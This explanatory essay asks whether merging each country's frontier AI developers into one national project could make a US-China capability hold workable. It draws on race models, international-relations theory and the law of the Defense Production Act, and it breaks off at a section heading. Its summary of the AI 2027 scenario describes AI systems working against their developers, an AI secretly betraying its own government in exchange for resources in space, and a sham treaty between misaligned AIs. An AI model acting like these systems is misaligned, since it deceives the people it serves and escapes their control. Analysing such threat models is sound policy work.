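# Reducing the AI race to a US-China agreement by consolidating each country's developers

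## What the proposal says and where it comes from

A capability hold is an agreement to stop at a chosen level of AI capability while safety research catches up. Supporters would pick a level at which AI systems already speed up research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Under one proposal, the United States and China would first each merge their frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the most capable level yet reached, into a single national project. The two governments could then negotiate the hold between themselves, instead of many companies racing each other.

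People want a hold because AI may become highly capable before anyone knows how to control it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) arrives soon. They think the missing alignment research may take decades. Anthropic, a leading American developer, is less sure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes Anthropic's view that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. A hold would give researchers time to find out how hard it is, and setting the hold at a fairly high level of capability would let AI systems do some of that work.

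If the leading developer stops alone, a developer that did not stop will overtake it once its lead runs out. The lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this in a fictional month-by-month history. In September 2027 the leading American company, "OpenBrain", finds signs that its newest system is working against it. The safety staff want to shelve the system and go back to its predecessor. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and "DeepCent", the Chinese leader, is two months behind.

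The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and humanity eventually dies. In the other, it retreats to a more transparent model that speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the dangerous one, and by December it has lost its lead. The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real, because a lead of months is too short for research that may need years.

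### The four claims

The case for consolidation tries to get round this with a chain of claims:

1. Each country merges its frontier developers into one national project.
2. Each government can then bind its project, so that its promise to stop covers all frontier development on its territory.
3. Two governments can agree where many companies cannot.
4. The agreement lasts long enough for safety research to use the time.

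Later sections test each link. The order matters because the merging comes before any benefit. If the two governments could have agreed without merging their developers, the merging was unnecessary. If they merge their developers and then fail to agree, or agree and fall out after three months, two state-backed projects will be racing each other with no hold in place.

### How much merging

Consolidation means bringing a country's frontier AI development under one organisation, by merger, state direction or nationalisation. Governments can do this to different degrees.

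Coordinated regulation stops short of consolidation, since the companies stay separate and one set of rules limits what any of them may train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, relies on such limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. In a state-directed consortium, companies continue to exist but share research and divide up the work under government direction. Pooling computing power goes further, since a company without enough chips cannot train a frontier model, whatever its staff know. Under full nationalisation, the state owns the developer.

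Pooling can achieve much of what nationalisation would. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law under which the US president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used it to monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training would in effect ban such training outside its own project, without taking ownership of any AI company. That is a literal reading of the Act, and she notes that its feasibility is in dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic during a contract dispute that he could invoke the Act, though he wanted access to the company's technology, not a merger.

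In a two-party deal, the United States and China would each answer for all frontier development on their territory. Each government would need to know whether anyone outside the other country's project could still train a frontier model, which matters more than who owns the project. Nationalising one company would not be enough if it still had two well-equipped private rivals, while a private monopoly under a strict government contract might be.

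### Forecasts of a national project

The proposal combines claims from authors who disagree with one another. None of the works that shaped it argues all four claims, and several of these authors predicted consolidation without recommending it.

The forecast reached a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across intellectual work), and that they would decide to start one. He also thought such a project was the best available course, partly because a single American effort with a comfortable lead could slow down at dangerous moments. But he had little hope for a treaty while the race was close, because he thought breakout would be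 too easy. Breakout means leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, to reach a decisive capability before the other side can respond. He proposed making China an offer once the American lead was secure. Aschenbrenner therefore supports merging the American companies but rejects the agreement that the merger is supposed to make possible.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, soon recommended such a project outright, also with the aim of winning. In 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse).

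*AI 2027* gives a much fuller picture, including what two consolidated countries might do next. In its scenario, China consolidates its developers first. In mid-2026 its leadership, short of chips and worried about falling behind, sets up a channel through which AI companies share information. By the end of that year the companies are sharing trained models and splitting tasks between their datacentres, and over about a year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 about three quarters of the country's AI computing power serves DeepCent. China is trying to catch up. It has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at that point, against 70% for American companies together, and centralisation is its only advantage.

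The American government takes longer: in February 2027 the president hears the case for nationalising OpenBrain but defers to advisers who warn against it. Only in the slowdown ending does he act, in November, when he uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Another 20% stays in American hands outside the project, in small clusters or critical uses. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this consolidation "soft nationalization". The heads of the trailing companies cooperate because they get a place in the merged project, which a committee of executives and officials, including the president, oversees.

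OpenBrain's retreat to a safer but weaker model is narrowing its lead over DeepCent, and the extra chips from consolidation are meant to protect that lead. This motive matters for the proposal because consolidation here lets one country slow down alone, where it would otherwise need a deal.

By December 2027 there are two projects of similar capability, both under heavy state control, and the proposal would lead us to expect an agreement. Diplomats are considering whether to do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the research into one international project, or set up an international regulator. Both countries have been working on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. They do nothing, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical checks would guarantee the other's honesty. China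 wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war, because it fears that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in computing power will become an insurmountable lead. In February 2028 the president's options include a compromise, but he chooses to race.

A treaty does follow in July 2028, three months after OpenBrain builds a superintelligence. The American and Chinese AI systems negotiate it, and both countries agree to replace their chips with hardware that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. The public text hides a secret deal in which DeepCent's system betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The treaty is not a capability hold, because it comes after AI has passed the dangerous threshold, and factories and new technologies keep multiplying while the chips are replaced. The racing ending also has a treaty,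 in 2029, but it is a sham between two misaligned AI systems.

A scenario is weak evidence about what governments would do, because its writers choose the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Still, they wrote the slowdown ending to find a likely way for humans to stay in control. They included two national projects in it, and did not think an early deal was plausible enough to include.

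### Plans with a deal and plans with a merger

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has since sorted strategies by letter. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on its blog, sets them out:

- **Plan A** is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow AI development down, with verification.
- **Plan B** has the US government on board but no strong agreement. The country builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AGI it can still control, and then "burns" the lead on automated alignment research. It works with willing projects and sabotages unwilling ones, such as Chinese ones.
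- **Plan C** leaves the race to companies. One or more of those in front care somewhat about alignment and gather as much computing power as they can, to buy time for safety work later.
- **Plan D** is a race between private companies in which the leader is unconcerned about alignment.

Marsh ranks Plan A far above the other plans. Gathering computing power is part of the plans without a deal, as a way to get further ahead.

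Marsh does give one argument for how consolidation could lead to an agreement. If Congress let the federal government pool computing power, the United States could expect to do better without a deal and China could expect to do worse, which would give China more reason to sign. Marsh is still wary of such laws and classes them as escalatory, partly because they would make racing more attractive to Washington. The argument also depends on which side is reluctant. If it is Beijing, American strength might persuade it to negotiate. In *AI 2027*, however, Beijing is asking for a deal and Washington is refusing, and more American strength makes Washington less willing to agree.

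In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full version of its preferred strategy, which the announcement calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments agree on a verified slowdown, which is also the aim of the consolidation proposal, but the industry looks quite different. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the essay's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" and reports that the group wants to spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Axios that developers should be transparent about everything except the model weights (the trained parameters), so that outsiders can check their work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to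 change the ending*, he regards Plan A as the least bad plan he knows of.

Plan A is also looser than a hold, because it doesn't require a fixed ceiling. Semafor described it as a temporary pause in frontier research, but the companies in it keep scaling slowly. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a related idea called "pacing", which would steer automated AI research towards making further automation safer. Pacing doesn't require a fixed ceiling either, and capabilities might still improve much faster under it than they do today.

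### The MIRI scenarios

Barnett and Scher divide the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them, perhaps for decades. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues present policy, with private companies in the lead. Under "Threat of Sabotage", fear of interference by rivals keeps capabilities down without an agreement. The authors rate the danger in each:

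| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and a reader who expects alignment to be easy would rate the national project less harshly. Consolidation does better on one risk, misuse, which is rated high under Light-Touch but low under a national project because a central project can apply safeguards and keep powerful models away from terrorists.

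Barnett and Scher trace the idea of a national project to Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and they reject it. The project they describe also differs from the one in the four-link chain, because its purpose is to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, which leaves little reason for a hold. They do ask how the people running such a project might notice that its strategy had become too dangerous and move to a halt, but they treat this as a way to make a bad situation somewhat safer.

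A national project could maintain a hold only if it were designed to, and Hastings-Woodhouse offers a partial design. Her project has a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models, risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or the leadership can trigger. One division tracks adversaries' progress and prepares for diplomacy, and another team develops the technology to verify an international limit on AI. These features bear on the chain's assumption that a government can bind its own project. A state that has put all its frontier development into one project in order to win may find that project hard to stop. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise.

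## Why two parties might hold where a dozen would not

The third claim in the chain is that two governments can agree where many companies cannot. It draws on an old idea in economics and international relations, that restraint gets harder as the number of parties grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose six American and six Chinese companies can each train a frontier model, so a capability hold needs all twelve to comply. If each government merged its six companies, the hold would need only two national projects to comply.

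### The temptation to defect

Suppose holding is worth a fixed amount V in every period and n parties split it equally, so each gets V/n. A party that defects takes all of V once. The others then stop holding, and the defector gets nothing after that.

Whether defecting pays depends on how much a party cares about later periods. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A benefit that arrives next period counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now, a benefit two periods away counts for δ², and so on. Keeping the hold indefinitely is then worth

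(V/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (V/n) / (1 − δ)

while defecting is worth V. Holding is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two parties and 11/12, or about 0.92, for twelve. Two national projects would keep the hold even if each cared only half as much about the next period as about this one. With twelve companies, every one would have to care about the next period almost as much as this one, so a single start-up about to run out of money could be enough to end the hold. Economists use the same calculation to explain why price-fixing cartels work better with few members.

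The length of a period, meaning the time a defector has before the others notice and respond, matters as much as the number of parties. If twelve companies can detect cheating within a month, each needs a monthly discount factor of 0.92, which compounds to about 0.35 over a year. If two states take a year to detect it, each needs a yearly discount factor of 0.5. With closer inspection, the twelve companies therefore face an easier condition than the two states.

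The formula also treats the value of holding as a fixed sum to divide. This describes commercial profit fairly well, but not survival. If the hold prevents a catastrophe, each party gets the full benefit however many others share it. The number of parties therefore matters less the more they value survival relative to profit. Suppose survival is worth as much to each party, in every period, as the whole commercial prize V, and that everyone eventually loses both if any party defects. The thresholds then fall to 0.25 for two parties and about 0.46 for twelve.

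A more serious problem is that the repeated-game argument assumes the defector gets nothing afterwards. If a breakout delivers a decisive capability, the others cannot punish the defector, because it no longer needs their cooperation. A party that could take V in every later period would defect whatever its discount factor, whether there were two parties or twelve. The argument therefore works best for a hold set well below the level at which a short sprint could win outright.

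### Pairs and odds

Twelve parties form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2), and in each pair both sides need some confidence that the other will comply. Two parties form only one pair, but this comparison exaggerates what a merger achieves, because most of the reduction is possible without one. If each government bound its six companies by law and the two governments dealt with each other, there would be 13 relationships, twelve between a government and a company and one between the governments.

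Full compliance is also more likely with fewer parties. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of complying for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve comply is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. For two parties, it is about 90%. Over three years, these chances fall to about 16% and 74%.

This comparison assumes that a national project is as reliable as a company, which is not guaranteed. Both parties are more likely to comply than all twelve companies only if each party's chance of complying is above about 73.5%, the square root of 54%. That is also the chance that six companies all comply if each is 95% likely to, so merging six companies improves the odds only if the merged project is more likely to comply than all six companies are.

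There are reasons to expect a state to meet this standard. It has other treaties and a reputation to protect, and one chain of command is easier to hold to a decision than six. But a state can hide work at classified sites, and no court or regulator has authority over it as a government does over a company. No agreement of this kind exists, so there is no data on how often states keep them.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Companies under the same law and inspectors will tend to comply or fail together. In the extreme case, where the six companies in each country always behave alike, the chance that all twelve comply is 90%, the same as for two national projects. Good enforcement at home could therefore provide much of the benefit that seems, from the arithmetic, to come from the merger.

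Some failures are also worse than others. One defector among twelve similar companies has about a twelfth of the frontier resources, while a defector among two national projects might have half. A two-party agreement fails less often on these numbers, but if it fails, the other side faces a much stronger opponent.

### What states have found with fewer players

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, gives the standard account of why the number of governments affects cooperation. Oye argues that adding governments makes it harder to work out what everyone wants and to negotiate a deal. It also raises the chance of including one that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to carry out its side, or cannot tell cooperation from cheating. This second point goes further than the 95% example because it allows the parties to differ.

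Oye's other reason is that punishment is harder to target in a larger group. In a two-party deal, each side can answer cheating by cheating in return, which hurts only the original cheat. Oye extends the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, from two prisoners to twenty. A prisoner who retaliates against one confession by confessing next time hurts all the others too, and cooperation may collapse. Among twelve developers, if one cheated and another resumed training in response, the ten that kept their word would face two racing rivals.

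To illustrate, he contrasts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which two governments managed to avoid war, with July 1914, when many governments had to identify one another's interests and failed. The alliances of 1914 also meant that retaliating against one member was in effect retaliating against all. These cases fit the theory, but they differ in more than the number of players, since leaders in 1962 knew what nuclear weapons could do. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the essay that closes the same collection, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) conclude that the number of players, common interests and the prospect of future dealings explain cooperation to a considerable extent. They add that perceptions always matter and often decide the outcome.

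Oye also considers remedies other than keeping the number of players small. Governments can agree on common rules that define cheating, and jointly punish only the cheat. Western countries did something like this with CoCom, the committee through which they limited exports of military technology to the Soviet Union. Its list of banned goods defined which sales counted as defection, so members had no need to retaliate over the rest. But governments must already cooperate a good deal to build such a system.

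Cutting the number of players also has drawbacks. A deal among fewer parties usually brings smaller gains, and it can harm outsiders, who may then try to undermine it. It is also useless where one outsider can supply what the deal is meant to withhold, as in Oye's example of a strategic embargo. A merger brings a country's own developers inside the deal, but developers in third countries would still be outside it, and one capable outsider could defeat a hold just as a single supplier can break an embargo.

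### The parties inside each party

Counting each country as one party hides the politics within it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), describes international bargaining as a game on two boards. A leader negotiates with foreign governments on one board and, on the other, with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. The paper calls the set of deals that would win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets, so the smaller these are, the more likely the talks are to fail. A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession on the ground that it would never pass at home.

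Support at home does not have to come through a vote. Putnam notes that Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so the need for domestic support applies to China as well as to the United States. He also cites a remark attributed to John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, that a bilateral negotiation usually takes three agreements, one between the two parties and one within each. By that count, the two-party example needs at least three agreements, even though it has only one pair of parties.

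Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price customs rule, but Congress never ratified the change. The repeated game covers only deliberate cheating. A sincere and patient president, with a discount factor near 1, could still fail to deliver a hold, and fear of that failure can stop the other side from signing.

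Merging the developers would change domestic politics in ways that could help or hurt the chances of a hold. The government would have one organisation to manage instead of six companies with their own shareholders and lobbyists. But that organisation would have a large budget and powerful patrons, and its leaders might be the strongest domestic opponents of a hold.

Putnam's main case is more encouraging. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before President Carter did, and he kept his promise although he could have reneged. Putnam argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. By analogy, a hold would depend on strong factions in both Washington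 and Beijing that wanted it for their own reasons, and merging each country's developers does not create such factions.

### Racing without an agreement

Fewer developers might make a race safer even if nobody agrees to a hold. In the best-known model of this, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

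A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so the added danger is ε/n. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the added danger, at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

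Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for two teams and for twelve, with enmity at its maximum of 1 and µ at 2. Setting µ at 2 means that the range of skill is twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with twelve teams |
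|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 85% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 85% |

Going from twelve teams to two cuts the risk sharply in every row, by an amount that depends on µ. When µ is 1, the risk with two teams is 50% in the first row and 67% in the other two, compared with about 92% in all three rows with twelve teams.

Adding teams always increases the risk when nobody knows any team's capability or everybody knows all of them. When each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the risk at high µ, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. This exception matters little in practice here. With enmity at 0.5, twelve teams are safer than two under the formulas only when µ is above about 7.5, and by then the risk is only about 1.3% with either number of teams.

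The finding that teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities is more awkward for a two-party deal. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, while one that knows it is far ahead has less reason to. The table shows that information makes a large difference with two teams and almost none with twelve. Inspectors checking a hold would produce this kind of knowledge, and if the hold collapsed, two projects that knew they were level might race harder than two that were guessing.

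Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging groups is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In the no-information case, though, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With µ at 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) face a 50% risk, while twelve teams with mild enmity (e = 0.15) face about 44%. Six companies in one country may dislike losing to one another far less than either government dislikes losing to the other. Merging the companies would then remove the milder rivalry but not change what each state gains by beating the other, including the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that some analysts ascribe to the two states.

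Competition between companies also has benefits that a merger would lose. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety work. It also points out that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing. Some racing could continue between teams inside a merged project.

### Newer models of the race

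In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single choice about safety. In more recent models, developers choose how fast to go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab.

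Each lab counts only part of the danger it adds, because its rivals bear the rest. It also stands to take the prize from them. Both effects grow with the number of labs, so the cut in cumulative hazard that each lab requires before it will accept a month's delay rises from 0.05 with two labs to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, the required cut is only 0.0025.

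In Gan's main calibration, two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. At four labs, research already takes all the computing power not reserved for safety, so a dozen could hardly race harder. If three labs follow a common rule, the risk falls to 6%, but if one of them slows to the same pace on its own, the risk falls only to 57%. Reducing the field to two without an agreement still leaves the risk at 53%, so it achieves much less than an agreement does.

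The percentages deserve little trust, because Gan fits the model to a 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The effect of adding labs also depends on how their risks combine. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which range from one lab to five. The model also assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power when the number of labs changes, whereas a merger would pool it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), whose work Gan summarises, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more developers shifts them towards speed. The two approaches therefore agree on the direction of the effect.

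Other models give reasons to doubt that two is a safe number. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is stable and racing by both is not. In between, either outcome can be stable, so the same two firms might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, two governments that thought the danger small would race even without other competitors.

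They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite result on information because its teams choose only once, and use what they know about their rivals to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can react over time can instead use that information to catch cheating. A hold is closer to this second situation, so transparency should help while the hold lasts, even if it could intensify a race afterwards.

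*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who may race to move first despite a shared danger. It acknowledges that the real race may also include companies and smaller states, and argues that its central result would still hold with more players. If so, the pressure to move first does not come from the number of racers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little behavioural evidence. Participants in a simplified race against a single opponent were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a government would behave.

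An agreement between two countries may also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that pause together while their stocks of chips keep growing. Cooperation is possible in this model, and having only two players makes it easier, but each country still gains from advancing in secret, and they may still race. As chips accumulate, a secret programme would need less time to reach the frontier at which the leader paused. In the paper's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side.

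The time is shorter still when the two countries have similar computing power. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If consolidation helped the weaker country close the gap in usable computing power, the two sides would have less time to catch each other cheating.

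## Whether the race can be reduced to two parties

The twelve-company example gave the United States and China six developers each. In late 2026 the actual split was uneven, with a few American companies leading and many Chinese companies close behind. Merging developers would be a different task in each country, and some developers are outside the authority of both governments.

### Counting the developers

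Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as companies that build their own models. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, by September Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (the company Gul calls xAI) all had models ahead of Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Adding Google makes five American developers at or near the frontier, more than Gul's three main competitors but fewer than the seven companies he names.

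Among Chinese developers, The Korea Times singles out Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi K3), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Gul names eleven more, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and says dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models.

A hold must cover every developer that could pass the agreed ceiling while it lasts, so the longer lists are the relevant ones. If the ceiling is today's frontier and the hold lasts two years, a company that is now a year behind could pass the ceiling before the hold ends.

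New companies also keep joining the race. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry are now building large language models. Gul gives the example of Meituan, a food-delivery company that released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though those rankings reflect use more than capability. Merging today's companies would have little lasting effect unless the government also stopped others from joining.

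The gap between the two countries is small and changes quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth about two months later, after American companies released newer models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) were about four months behind the best closed models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

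China may be close behind the United States partly because its developers learn from American models. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Beijing rejects the accusation. If it is true, an American national project that sold its best models to fewer customers would give Chinese developers less to copy, and the American lead might grow.

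### What the Defense Production Act allows

An American president who wanted to combine the country's AI developers into one project would probably look first at the Defense Production Act (DPA), the law that the president uses in *AI 2027*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the DPA has three titles still in force. Title I covers defence contracts and the distribution of essential supplies. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII allows voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives the government can call into service.

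*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two quite different powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it buys something a company already sells, and agencies use it regularly. The second lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this second power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then.

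An order to pool computing power would rely on the government's authority to allocate resources. Rozenshtein did not consider such an order, but the test he applied to the Pentagon's demands in its dispute with Anthropic helps assess one. He asks whether the government wants an existing product on new terms or a product the company does not make, because the law more clearly supports the first kind of demand. Cloud companies already sell datacentre capacity, so an order assigning it to a national project would look more like rationing copper than like forcing Anthropic to retrain its model, a demand Rozenshtein thinks courts might resist.

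The size of the order would create further legal problems. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The president must also find that the material in question is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips might qualify, but a president whose real aim was to stop other companies from training models would be stretching a law meant to get things made. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, says in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government has ever used the Act to make a company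 produce something the company considers unsafe.

The Act does not cover several steps towards a single project. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It also does not mention taking shares in companies, as Senator Jack Reed pointed out at a hearing described by Lawfare, a legal publication. None of the three titles still in force gives the government power to force a merger or move a company's researchers to a new employer.

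Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked part of it on 22 October to support oil production, so the administration was treating at least that part as still in force. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would extend the Act to 2031. It would also allow the government to prioritise contracts only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president can declare a national emergency himself, so he could still use the power by declaring one first.

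Rozenshtein adds that the government may not need to win in court, since a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. That is plausible for a contract dispute, but owners who would lose their company in a merger have far more reason to sue. Because refusing a formal order is a crime, he expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

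### Mergers, contracts and export controls

The companies could also merge by choice. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, which a merger of all the leading developers would be meant to do. Even if federal agencies declined to challenge it, state attorneys general and private parties could sue. For cooperation short of a merger, companies acting within a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act have a defence against antitrust suits. Such an agreement could cover a consortium that shares safety research, but it would give the government no power over a company that stayed out or left.

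Merging has also become more complicated commercially. Anthropic went public in November, so it now has public shareholders to satisfy. Google's frontier laboratory belongs to a company with many other businesses, which share its datacentres. Cloud computing is still the main use of American datacentres, so a government that took them for a national project would take capacity from ordinary customers.

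Government contracts give Washington influence over individual companies, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this influence is limited. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with threats and punitive measures. In late March, a federal court declared the Pentagon's conduct unlawful and blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then. The government can therefore use contracts to get several companies to accept similar conditions, but accepting them brought none of these companies closer to merging.

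Export controls proved more powerful. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. By October the administration had its own framework, still unpublished, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for models.

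Both measures leave the companies separate and regulate access to finished models. A hold would have to limit training, including for models that a company never releases. A government that can switch off a product overnight may still not know what the company is running in its datacentres.

### The argument over nationalisation

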